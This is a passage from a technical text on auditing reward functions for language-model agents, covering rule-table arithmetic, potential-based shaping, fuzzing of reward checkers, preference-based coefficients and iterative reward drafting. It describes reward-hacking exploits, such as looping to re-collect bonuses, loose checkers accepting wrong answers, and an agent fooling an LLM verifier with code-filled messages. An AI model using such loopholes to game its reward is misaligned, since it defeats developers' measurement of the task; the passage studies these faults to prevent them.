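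A list of permitted functions protects against accidents but not against deliberate attacks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes a similar set-up, with a time limit, for running short programs, and warns that it is not a sandbox for untrusted code. This limitation matters most for coding tasks, where computing the reward means running whatever code the policy writes.

### Adding up the rule table

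The next check takes an hour and can be done by hand. The auditor calculates the highest reward a failed attempt can earn, then the reward the policy earns by undoing a step and repeating it.

In an ALFWorld task where the destination is a drawer, the four subgoal changes earn 4.0 in total, arriving at the drawer earns 0.2, opening it earns 0.2, and correct placement earns 0.5. These main shaping terms total 4.9, more than the terminal reward of 3.0. A policy has to make progress to collect them, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. It matters more whether a failed attempt can outscore a successful one.

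An attempt that opens the drawer but never puts the object in earns a reward of 3.4. The final command, which puts the object in, adds 4.5 (1.0 for the subgoal, 0.5 for the placement and 3.0 for success). It would take 15 invalid commands, at a penalty of 0.3 each, to cancel that gain, and an attempt has only 30 steps. A successful attempt therefore scores well above a failed one, provided the policy can't collect any of the bonuses repeatedly.

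The previous section described a policy that carries the mug away from the sink and back, earning 0.53 per round trip under one reading of the rules. Under another reading, in which both bonuses repeat and the wandering penalty doesn't apply, the policy loses 0.41 by leaving and earns 1.09 by coming back.

| Subgoal bonus repeats | Arrival bonus repeats | Net reward for the round trip | Net reward with the wandering penalty |
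|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +0.68 | +0.53 |
| Yes | No | +0.48 | +0.33 |
| No | Yes | −0.32 | −0.47 |
| No | No | −0.52 | −0.67 |

The loop increases the agent's total reward if the subgoal bonus repeats and reduces it otherwise, regardless of the answers to the other questions. Neither the ALFWorld rules nor the drafting prompt that Xie and colleagues published specifies whether the bonus repeats.

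This loop is only a possible defect. The trained agent succeeded in 89.6% of unseen games and showed no sign of it. An auditor with the code could check for it in a minute by scripting an agent that leaves the sink and returns, then printing the reward.

Training also discounts later rewards by 0.98 per step, which makes any delay costly. A policy standing at the sink with the mug can earn 4.49 by putting it down at once. If it makes one round trip first, on the reading that nets 0.68, the discounted total is:

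$$-0.41 + 0.98 \times 1.09 + 0.98^2 \times 4.49 \approx 4.97$$

The delay reduces the reward by about 0.18, so the policy would still get more reward by looping. If only the arrival bonus repeats, the same calculation gives 3.99, and the policy gets more reward by putting the mug down.

The auditor should ask the same question about picking up the mug. The subgoal changes when the agent picks up the target, so the agent might earn another 1.0 by putting the mug back on the countertop and picking it up again. The penalty for a step backward applies only late in the task and may not cover this case.

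In WebShop, the step limit gives some protection against a policy that collects reward by clicking options repeatedly. Suppose a request specifies three options and the policy earns 0.15 for every click on a required option, even one it has already selected. The policy can avoid the penalty for going from one action to another and back by clicking the three in rotation. After a search and a click on the product, 13 of the 15 steps remain. If the policy spends them all on option clicks, it earns a total of 1.90, including the one-time 0.10 for completing the options, while a correct purchase in six steps earns 3.49. With a limit of 30 steps, the clicks would earn 4.00, more than the purchase, so a change to the step limit is a reason to recalculate these totals.

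The policy could also click options twelve times and then buy on the last step, which would earn 4.75. The limit therefore stops the loop from replacing the purchase but not from delaying it. The policy that Xie and colleagues trained averaged 6.8 steps in WebShop, so it evidently bought without much delay.

An auditor can use arithmetic to find loops, overlapping bonuses and badly chosen ratios, but only after thinking of the right sequence of actions. The auditor also has to assume that the tracker reports the facts correctly.

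### Shaping that cannot pay for a loop

Nobody has to hunt for loops if the shaping pays only for changes in potential, *F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), as in the formula from the previous section. This is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add it to any task without changing which policy is best. Written out over a rollout of *T* steps, the discounted total is:

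$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum depends only on those two, whatever the route between them.

In the household task, the potential could be the number of completed subgoals, which is 3 when the agent stands at the sink with the mug. Leaving lowers the potential to 2 and gives a reward of 0.98 × 2 − 3 = −1.04. Returning gives 0.98 × 3 − 2 = +0.94. With the second step discounted, the round trip totals −0.119, the same as the agent would get for standing still at the sink for two steps.

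The guarantee holds only if the discount factor in the shaping term matches the one in training. The potential may depend on the situation, including the tracker's record, but not on the command the policy chooses. The attempts must also start from the same point, because otherwise Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) differs between them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that, for endless tasks, such shaping is certain to preserve a reward function's ranking of two behaviors only if both start from the same distribution of states. A GRPO group meets this condition when all its rollouts begin from the same state of the same task.

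The last condition is that the designer has to set the potential to zero when the rollout ends, for whatever reason it ends. In an endless task, γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>T</sub>) approaches zero on its own, but with a limit of 30 steps it doesn't. An agent still holding the mug at the sink when time ran out would keep a reward of 0.98<sup>30</sup> × 3, or about 1.64, for its progress. Setting the potential to zero removes that reward on the last step.

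Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe for every task, so anyone who uses another form has to know something about the particular task that makes it harmless. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards of other forms, and showed how to construct potentials from the distance to a goal or from the subgoals reached so far.

For GRPO, however, the guarantee removes much of the reason for shaping. If the potential is zero at the end, every rollout of a task receives the same shaping total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Four failed rollouts would still have equal rewards, so the policy would learn nothing from them. The step-by-step version that Xie and colleagues use has the same problem, because the shaping from step *t* onward adds up to −Φ(*s*<sub>t</sub>) whichever command the policy chooses next. Potential-based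 shaping is more useful in algorithms such as PPO, which train a second network to predict future reward and can learn from a step before the rollout ends.

One compromise is to add a reward for each subgoal gained, subtract the same amount for each subgoal lost, and leave the remaining total in place when the rollout ends. The undiscounted shaping total then equals the progress at the end of the rollout. Repeatedly gaining and losing a subgoal adds no net reward, and a failed rollout that ends with more progress still scores higher than one with less, which gives GRPO a difference to learn from. However, shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, so the designer must reward success clearly more than the best failure.

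The drafts of Wang, Tang and colleagues don't have the original potential-based form, because they lack the discount correction and may include penalties for lack of progress. The ALFWorld penalties don't fit it either. An invalid command leaves the situation unchanged, so a potential can't penalise it more than any other command that changes nothing. Even a one-time bonus differs, because no later reward cancels it. A designer who wants the guarantee could ask the drafting model for a potential for each subgoal and calculate the differences in hand-written code.

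### Replaying recorded attempts

Besides checking the written rules with arithmetic, a developer can test the running code by feeding recorded attempts through the tracker and the rules and printing the total for each term. A term that is zero in every attempt probably has a faulty condition. Sorting the attempts by total reward shows whether any failed attempt ranks above a successful one.

The recordings have to include failures, unlike the expert solutions that Xie and colleagues replayed for WebShop. An untrained or half-trained policy can produce plenty of them, but a person may have to label them.

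*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone apps such as email, a calendar and a taxi service. Its scoring program, called a verifier, compares the agent's actions with a list of correct actions written by people. The verifier checks only actions that change something, such as sending a message, so agents can look up information freely. Code compares the parts that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model compares free text. The method therefore still uses a live judge, but most of it is ordinary code.

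The researchers hand-labelled 450 attempts by agents built on various models. The verifier's verdicts matched the labels in 98% of cases. It accepted 95% of the correct attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. The researchers also gave the same language model all the actions and criteria in one prompt and asked for a verdict. Those verdicts matched the labels in only 72% of cases, and barely half of the attempts the model accepted were correct. Leaving the exact comparisons to code evidently made a large difference.

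Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that a rule is reliable. If a rule gives the reward for success to none of *n* failed attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate *p* is the solution of (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which is about 3/*n*. A rule that makes no errors on 100 failed attempts could therefore still have a false-positive rate of 3%. This limit applies only to policies that fail in the same ways as those in the recordings.

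### Altering correct attempts

A developer who has only a few correct attempts can make more test cases by altering them. Froger and colleagues began by altering known-correct actions, sometimes keeping the attempt valid and sometimes making it invalid, and checked that the verdict was correct in each case.

The verifier's rules can be used to choose which changes to test. If two actions both depend on a third but not on each other, swapping them should not change the result. Answering the wrong email or sending a message through the wrong app should turn a pass into a failure. When an action must happen at a certain time, the verifier accepts it up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, so an obvious test is to move the action just inside and just outside each limit.

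For the mug task, an altered attempt should still succeed if it opens an extra cupboard first, takes a different route, or uses the second mug when any mug will do. It should fail if it leaves out the last command, or if it puts the mug into the sink and takes it out again. The last case shows whether the success rule checks the final state or only an event along the way. Because the rules also contain shaping terms, the developer should compare total rewards as well as verdicts. Opening an extra cupboard should reduce the total reward much less than failing the task does.

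Changes that leave an attempt valid deserve at least as much effort as changes that make it invalid, since drafted programs reject correct attempts more often than they accept wrong ones. Someone who hasn't seen the rules should choose the changes that keep an attempt valid. Yin and colleagues found that drafting models often tested their mistaken conditions only on solutions those conditions allowed, and a person who has just read the rules could easily do the same.

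Froger and colleagues warn that such tests catch only behavior that someone has anticipated, and that altered attempts may not resemble what a real agent does. For example, when they used an early version of their verifier as a reward, the agent learned to answer search questions with messages full of increasingly complex code. The messages contained no answer, but the language model inside the verifier accepted them. They stopped this by adding a check on message style. Fixed rules contain no language model that could make this mistake, but they may have other gaps that nobody would think to test.

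### Fuzzing

Fuzzing automatically generates large numbers of strange inputs to find ones that a program handles wrongly. It tests more cases than altering inputs by hand, but someone still has to choose the kinds of change and provide an independent judgment of the right verdict.

Ray tested reward checkers for three kinds of output: answers to arithmetic problems, tool calls written in JSON (a standard text format for data), and short Python functions. For each kind, Ray wrote two short programs, a loose checker with ordinary bugs added deliberately and a strict checker without them, then ran both on the same generated outputs. Any output that the loose checker accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit.

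| Output | The loose checker | The strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Math answer | Takes the first number anywhere in the text | Reads the marked final answer |
| Math answer | Accepts an answer without a marker | Requires the marker |
| Math answer | Ignores contradictory final answers | Rejects them |
| Math answer | Accepts a wrong value close to the right one | Allows almost no deviation |
| Tool call | Checks only that the required fields exist | Checks the tool's name and the values |
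| Tool call | Ignores unexpected fields | Rejects them |
| Tool call | Keeps one value if a field appears twice | Rejects duplicates |
| Tool call | Picks a call out of surrounding text | Requires the call alone |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests | Also runs hidden tests |
| Code | Accepts the expected result as printed text | Requires the function to return it |
| Code | Has no time limit | Stops programs that run too long |

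Over ten runs, the loose checkers accepted 83% of the wrong math answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. The results show that fuzzing can find bugs of this kind without training a model. The rates don't measure how common such errors are in practice, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the outputs to trigger them.

More useful for a builder is what happened when Ray added the checks one at a time.

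| Output | False-positive rate as checks are added in order |
|---|---|
| Math answer | 83% at first; 23% with a required marker; 23% after rejecting contradictions; 0% with tight tolerance |
| Tool call | 87% at first; 75% after checking the tool's name; 37% after checking values; 25% without extra fields; 12% without duplicates; 0% with an exact format |
| Code | 55% at first; 26% after requiring returned values; 0% with hidden tests |

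A check may seem useless only because an earlier check already removed the same errors. For example, rejecting contradictions had no effect once the marker was compulsory. Ray's code checker also gained nothing from testing the function's name or adding a time limit at the end. A developer would still be unwise to leave out the time limit, because a program that never finishes can hold up a training run.

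Stricter checks also accept fewer ways of writing an answer. Ray tried existing open-source checkers on some of the same outputs. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so a more lenient developer might not count them as errors. A checker built on the algebra package SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, so the narrower format did no harm in this test, but it would if a policy wrote correct answers in a format the checker can't read.

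A perfect score can also be meaningless. The checker jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it hadn't parsed any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many outputs a checker could read, along with its false positives. All the generated tool calls and programs in the main test were wrong, so the test couldn't show whether the strict versions reject correct ones. A developer who fuzzes only with wrong attempts won't find out whether a checker rejects correct outputs, which seems to be the more common fault in drafted checkers.

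Ray then tested how easily a search could find the bugs from the reward alone. The search drew answers from a fixed set of templates, kept those with a high reward, altered them and repeated. With the loose math checker as the reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of the final answers. With the strict checker as the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and the strict checker accepted 76% of the final answers. In a separate test, two random tries were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials for math and 98 of 100 for tool calls. No language model took part in these experiments, and the templates contained many exploits from the start, so the results don't predict how fast a real policy would find one.

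Testing agent rules requires sequences of commands instead of single answers. A developer could start the household simulator from points along recorded solutions, issue random commands, and flag every rollout that earns a high reward even though the mug is not in the sink in the simulator's final state. Without these starting points, random commands would rarely get as far as the sink. The developer could then vary the highest-scoring failures, as Ray's search did. This might find the round trip from the arithmetic above, if it exists, along with loops that no auditor thought of. To catch loops that end in success, the search would also have to flag successful rollouts that earn far more than the direct solution.

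### Comparing the ranking with a person's

All the checks so far need a clear idea of right and wrong. But many attempts are only better or worse than others, and people find it easier to say which of two is better than to score each one. A developer can therefore check whether the rules rank attempts as a person would.

Comparing a single pair of outcomes is often enough to expose a bad reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for training self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nobody would prefer the crash, but seven of the nine reward functions they could calculate gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

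A second test measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose that *A* is a risky attempt that fails, *B* is the safe alternative, and *C* is the risky attempt that succeeds. The reward is indifferent between taking the risk and playing safe when the probability of success *p* satisfies:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Here *G* is the total reward. By this measure, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers would be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine functions.

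Under the WebShop rules, once the policy has selected all the required options, a correct purchase earns 3.0 and buying the wrong product is penalized no more than any other step. So by the same formula, buying is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero. That suits a benchmark that counts both a wrong purchase and no purchase as failures, but a real customer might want the agent to buy only if the product is at least 90% likely to be right. The penalty *x* for a wrong purchase would then have to be 27, so that 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.1*x*.

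A penalty this large could teach a weak policy never to buy anything. Knox and colleagues discuss the same problem with penalties for collisions. They suggest starting with a policy that is already good, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

To test for loopholes, they recommend taking an attempt with some unwanted behavior, changing it as little as possible to remove that behavior, and comparing the total rewards. If the version with the unwanted behavior earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. For the household rules, this would mean comparing a solution that includes a round trip with the same solution without it. Their list of eight checks also covers desired outcomes that the reward omits and outcomes that it counts twice.

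With more than a few pairs, it helps to have a single number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient, where a trajectory is the record of one attempt. It compares the person's preferences with those implied by the total rewards:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X*<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

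In their example, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, which succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, earns 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks this option above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if both attempts in each pair start from the same state. The best pairs to compare are therefore attempts at the same game.

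However, the coefficient depends only on the order of the totals, while GRPO also uses the distances between them. In the first mug example, the four rollouts earned 4, 1, 1 and 0. Raising the pick-up bonus to 6 changed the totals to 9, 6, 6 and 0 but kept the order. If a person ranked the rollouts in that order, the coefficient would be a perfect 1 for both versions, even though the second makes training reinforce the two attempts that stopped halfway.

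### Does the coefficient help?

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world, in which an agent has to find food and water. Participants picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. The preferences used to calculate the coefficient came from the task's performance measure instead of a person, so they were more consistent than a real person's would be. The comparison also left out the time it takes to rank attempts.

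In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 could see the total reward for each recorded landing and which landing of each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of test landings, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is barely significant in a one-sided test, and its size is very uncertain with so few people.

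The work was tedious in both groups. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly, and used it to train reward models from preferences. A developer might use the same idea to set the values in a drafted rule table without changing the conditions.

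Some evidence suggests that numerical values are the weak point of drafted rewards. In the racing game, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had GPT-4o write reward functions as weighted sums of simple components. The functions differed considerably, but their correlation with the best one rose to nearly 1 when the researchers adjusted their weights to match it. The functions apparently contained much the same components with different weights.

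It is less clear how many comparisons the coefficient needs. In the grid world, values from 12 attempts correlated closely with values from 1,200. But 12 attempts give 66 pairs to compare, and the researchers had chosen attempts that behaved very differently, which makes errors easier to see.

In a harder test, the racing study used the coefficient to predict which of two drafted rewards would train the better agent. A model that can interpret video supplied the preferences. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when they were based on about 100 or more comparisons.

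Disagreement between people also limits how high the coefficient can be. Players who knew the game agreed with one another on 78.5% of pairs. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of pairs agreed on, minus 1, so a reward that perfectly matched one player's preferences would score only about 0.57 against another's. A developer should find out how often people agree before setting a minimum score for a rule set.

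Ma, Subramanian and colleagues intended the coefficient to save training time. In each round, GPT-4o drafted ten rewards, and the researchers trained agents only on the five with the highest coefficients. But each round added just ten comparisons and they stopped after four rounds, so they concluded the filter had probably contributed little to their results.

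## Trial runs and revision of the rules

Hand calculation and replayed attempts show how much reward a rule set gives to behavior that someone has already imagined or recorded. A policy may find other behavior during training, so a developer can do a probe run, a short training run just to see what a policy does with the rules. If reward climbs while success stays near zero, the policy has probably found something that earns more reward than doing the task. A log of each reward term shows which terms that reward comes from.

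The drafting model can then use the trial results to revise the rules. The trials and revisions happen before the main run, so the rules that score it are fixed.

### Eureka and the search over many drafts

Ma, Liang and colleagues built Eureka around this loop in 2023. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and wrote 16 reward programs. The researchers trained a new policy on each program and kept the program whose policy scored best on a task metric, such as the success rate. GPT-4 then wrote 16 new versions based on the winning program and a record of how the metric and every reward term had changed during training. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so one task could take 400 training runs.

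Eureka's rewards beat rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. When GPT-4 saw only the task metric, without the record of individual reward terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Drafting 16 reward programs and then 16 revisions produced better scores than drafting 32 programs in a single round.

Eureka needs a task metric that the designer trusts, because it uses that metric to choose the best candidate in every round. If the metric is flawed, the search favors candidates that score well because of the flaw. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares Eureka with later methods, gives examples from simulated robots. Nine of 67 policies for walking or crawling scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, but the two researchers who watched the videos judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored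 well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Some tasks have no metric. Ma, Liang and colleagues let a person describe what was wrong with a humanoid's running style, and most of 20 viewers preferred the revised gait, although it was slower. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), language models also create the evaluation signals, which saves work but could build the same misunderstanding into both the reward and its test. Other methods ask a model to rate videos of the trained policy, but these ratings become less useful as the drafts get better. In the 2026 comparison, ratings by Claude Opus 5 differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the policy was good, compared with 0.23 for human ratings.

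Eureka also needs fast simulation. It used a simulator that runs on graphics cards and can speed up robot training by up to a thousand times. An agent built on a language model, however, has to generate text at every step. Xie and colleagues used 800 rollouts to train on WebShop, so 400 runs of that size would take 320,000 rollouts.

### Revising one draft from a diagnosis

Wang, Tang and colleagues use far fewer runs. They work on one draft at a time and tell the drafting model what seems to be wrong with it. For the grid worlds, the procedure is:

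1. The drafting model writes a reward function, which has to run without errors in the sandbox.
2. A new agent trains on it for 500 episodes (an episode is one rollout).
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the procedure skips to step 6.
4. Otherwise, a program compares the success rate and the mean reward with fixed thresholds and issues a warning for each condition that applies.
5. The drafting model receives its own code, the two numbers, the warnings and a standing list of common faults, and writes a new version. Steps 2 to 5 run at most three times.
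6. A new agent trains on the latest version for 3,000 episodes.

| Warning | Condition in the probe run |
|---|---|
| Reward without success | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | More than 1,000 episodes, success between 10% and 70%, improvement under 5 points |

The third warning can never appear in a probe of 500 episodes. The other two leave a wide range of results uncovered. For example, an agent that succeeds 29% of the time triggers neither.

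That was the success rate in the published example, the DoorKey-8×8 draft that rewarded the agent for every step on which it held the key. The first revision removed this reward and added a bonus for getting further across the grid, and success in the next probe rose to 67%. The second raised the bonuses for the key and the door and added more rewards for exploring, which brought success to 78%. The third dropped the exploration rewards and added a penalty for staying still too long. Success then reached 99% in full training. No warning applied at any point under the published thresholds, so the drafting model apparently worked from the numbers and the standing list, which includes an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

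The third revision goes into full training without being tested in a probe. This worked in the example, but if the last revision made the rules worse, the developer would not find out before the main run. A fourth probe could test that revision and would take another 500 episodes. The developer could also skip the last revision and use the best version already tested.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the drafting model, agents trained on revised rewards averaged 97.6% success on DoorKey-8×8 across ten seeds, compared with 58.3% for single drafts. On KeyCorridor they averaged 86.7%, compared with 31.2%. The revised rewards also beat single drafts on LavaGap and FourRooms, but agents trained without shaping did better than both, with 64% success on LavaGap compared with 54% for revised rewards, and 27% compared with 23% on FourRooms. The procedure has no option to remove the shaping altogether, but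 a probe with the terminal reward alone would add one.

The probes add as many as 1,500 episodes to the 3,000 of full training. To see whether the extra episodes explained the gain, the researchers trained agents on single drafts for 4,500 episodes. Success on DoorKey-8×8 stayed at 58%, but on KeyCorridor it rose to 55%, which reduced the probes' advantage there from 55 points to 32. Calls to the drafting model add little expense. In a later experiment with three models, 462 responses cost about $9.49, or two cents each.

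### Where the gain comes from

Compared with a single draft, the full procedure gives the drafting model more attempts, along with probe results, a list of common faults and specific warnings. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested some of these additions separately.

| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision from the two numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
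| Numbers and list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three separate drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Letting the model revise its rules is not enough by itself. On KeyCorridor, revising from the numbers alone gave worse results than the single drafts. Adding the list of faults raised success by 59 points, far too much to be due to chance.

The evidence that the warnings help is much weaker. Warnings added 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both confidence intervals include zero. The DoorKey difference comes almost entirely from one seed, where success was 1% without warnings and 100% with them. The other nine runs without warnings averaged 97%.

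A list of common faults doesn't depend on a probe, so it can go into the first prompt. The complete prompt described earlier already contained such advice, so the researchers had three drafting models revise the drafts those models had written from it. For each draft, the researchers trained one agent on the original and another on the revision, using the same seed for both.

| Drafting model | DoorKey-8×8, first draft → revised | KeyCorridor, first draft → revised |
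|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose with revision, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. The test had little power to detect a gain. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, revision improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. When only four runs differ, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 0.125, which the correction multiplies by six, so the result could not have been significant however large the improvements were. Revision may therefore help with some models and tasks, but a good first prompt removes much of the need for it.

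The original 86.7% on KeyCorridor was probably lucky. Haiku's figure was only 46.5%, and when the researchers ran the standard procedure on this task several more times as a baseline for other experiments, with three to five seeds each, the averages were 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%.

### Selecting a draft or revising it

A developer can also write several independent drafts, run a probe on each and keep the best. With three drafts, this costs the same 1,500 episodes as three rounds of revision. If each draft works with probability *p* and the probe always identifies a working one, the chance of ending up with a working draft from *n* attempts is:

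$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For DoorKey-8×8, where drafts tend to work either almost always or almost never, *p* is about 0.58, so three drafts should give 93%. The measured result was 92.3%. For KeyCorridor, *p* = 0.31 gives 67%, somewhat above the measured 60.1%. Selection therefore did about as well as simple probability predicts. Revision averaged higher on both tasks, but with ten seeds neither difference was clear.

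Another test combined the two approaches. Haiku wrote two drafts and revised the better one twice using only the numbers, and the researchers then trained an agent on the best of the four versions. Each version had a shorter probe of 375 episodes, which kept the total at 1,500. Success was 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the procedure with warnings. These differences could also be due to chance, but the combined method has the practical advantage that every version is probed before one is chosen.

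### False alarms

High reward with little success can be a sign of either reward hacking or normal learning. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but doesn't yet reach the goal, may trigger the first warning. Wang, Tang and colleagues checked the warnings by removing one at a time, with three seeds per test.

| Task | All warnings | Without "reward without success" | Without "shaping too weak" | Without "learning has stalled" |
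|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |

The paper concludes that the reward-hacking warning misfired on KeyCorridor and led the model to damage good rules. This may be true, but three seeds are too few to establish it. As the last column shows, success fell from 71% to 18% when the stalled-learning warning was removed, even though the probes were too short for that warning to appear and its removal changed nothing in the procedure. A rise from 71% to 100% could easily be chance as well. For the same reason, the tests of higher and lower thresholds don't point to a better setting.

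The failure on locomotion tasks is better established because its cause is known. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, simulated robots earn reward continuously for moving forward, and the tasks have no success condition, so the software recorded success as zero in every episode, while the mean reward was around 2,000 on HalfCheetah. The reward-hacking warning therefore appeared in every round, and the drafting model responded by removing useful reward terms.

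The researchers replaced it with warnings based on the trend. One warning appears if the average return falls by more than 10% from the first half of the probe to the second, and another if it changes by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but the revised rewards still did not clearly help. On Hopper, the agent needed more training, which diagnosing its reward could not provide. Training for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 with the default reward raised the return from 453 to 882, while the revised reward reached 472.

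The thresholds would also cause false alarms under the household rules. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal earns at most 1, so a mean reward of 0.5 is high for an agent that rarely succeeds. Under the ALFWorld rules, a policy legitimately earns 2.0 by finding the mug and picking it up. A policy that regularly got this far would cause a false alarm even if the designer raised the threshold to 1.5, half the reward for success. A better signal of hacking would be a reward higher than a failed attempt can earn without repeating anything, or the same bonus given several times in one rollout.

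### Fewer trial runs

Most of the computation in a search like Eureka's goes into training on drafts that turn out to be useless, so several newer methods try to avoid some of that training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) that Eureka's revisions made performance worse in 23% of cases on a group of robot tasks. In three quarters of these cases, the model had changed only the weights of the reward terms. On one task, it kept switching between the same few values.

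The language model therefore decides only which terms the reward contains, and Bayesian optimization sets their weights. This numerical method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. Before any training, the system compares the drafts and discards any that repeat another's terms. It gives each remaining term an uncertainty score, which is higher when fewer drafts contain a near-identical term, and runs more trials on drafts with unusual terms. Across 35 tasks, the system needed 52% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best result.

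Other methods make better use of past runs. *RF-Agent* (2026) stores tested rewards in a tree, and the search returns to promising branches instead of always revising the latest winner. But Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, found that in a tree search of this kind, 77% of the candidate rewards neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in any later prompt, so the drafting model couldn't learn from them.

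One system gives an agent files containing every earlier reward program, its score, the curve of each reward term and any error messages. The agent also keeps notes on what may have gone wrong. It can't start training runs or alter the recorded scores, so it can't improve its results by tampering with them. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, the system's average success after 128 candidates was 92%, compared with 79% for Eureka, the best of the five other methods. It had already passed the other methods' final results after 64 candidates. The advantage disappeared in traffic-signal control, where the simulator gives feedback at every step. A drafting model without built-in reasoning gained almost nothing from the extra information.

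A few methods choose between drafts without any training. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, use one expert attempt, a set of *N* recorded attempts of unknown quality and *H* copies of the expert attempt with random noise added. They score each reward function *R* by how often the expert comes out ahead:

$$S=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tau_i)\le\lambda\big]+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tilde\tau_h)<\lambda\big]\right)$$

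Here τ is a recorded attempt, τ̃ is a noisy copy, and λ is the expert's total reward with a small tolerance. A score of 1 means the expert beats everything else. The drafting model then compares the best and worst functions and revises the code. For household tasks, leaving out or swapping commands could replace random noise.

Rewards for treating intensive-care patients cannot be tested in trial runs. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) instead use hospital records to choose between drafted rewards. They check whether a higher total reward goes with survival and stable organ function, with recent measurements, and with improvement from little treatment.

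Tests based on such scores have the same limits as all tests on recorded behavior, and they may also be too easy to pass. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked whether each drafted reward scored an expert higher than a random policy, and the check rejected none of about 600 drafts.

The same comparison suggests caution about elaborate search methods in general. It tested 30 design choices on nine robot tasks, and only four clearly helped: judging a draft by the checkpoint with the highest reward instead of the last one, summarizing the feedback, ranking drafts by task success, and showing the drafting model the last four turns of the conversation. One method, CARD, trained on a single draft per round and used about a tenth of the training steps of the others. It did worse than they did, but by less than the difference in training steps would suggest.

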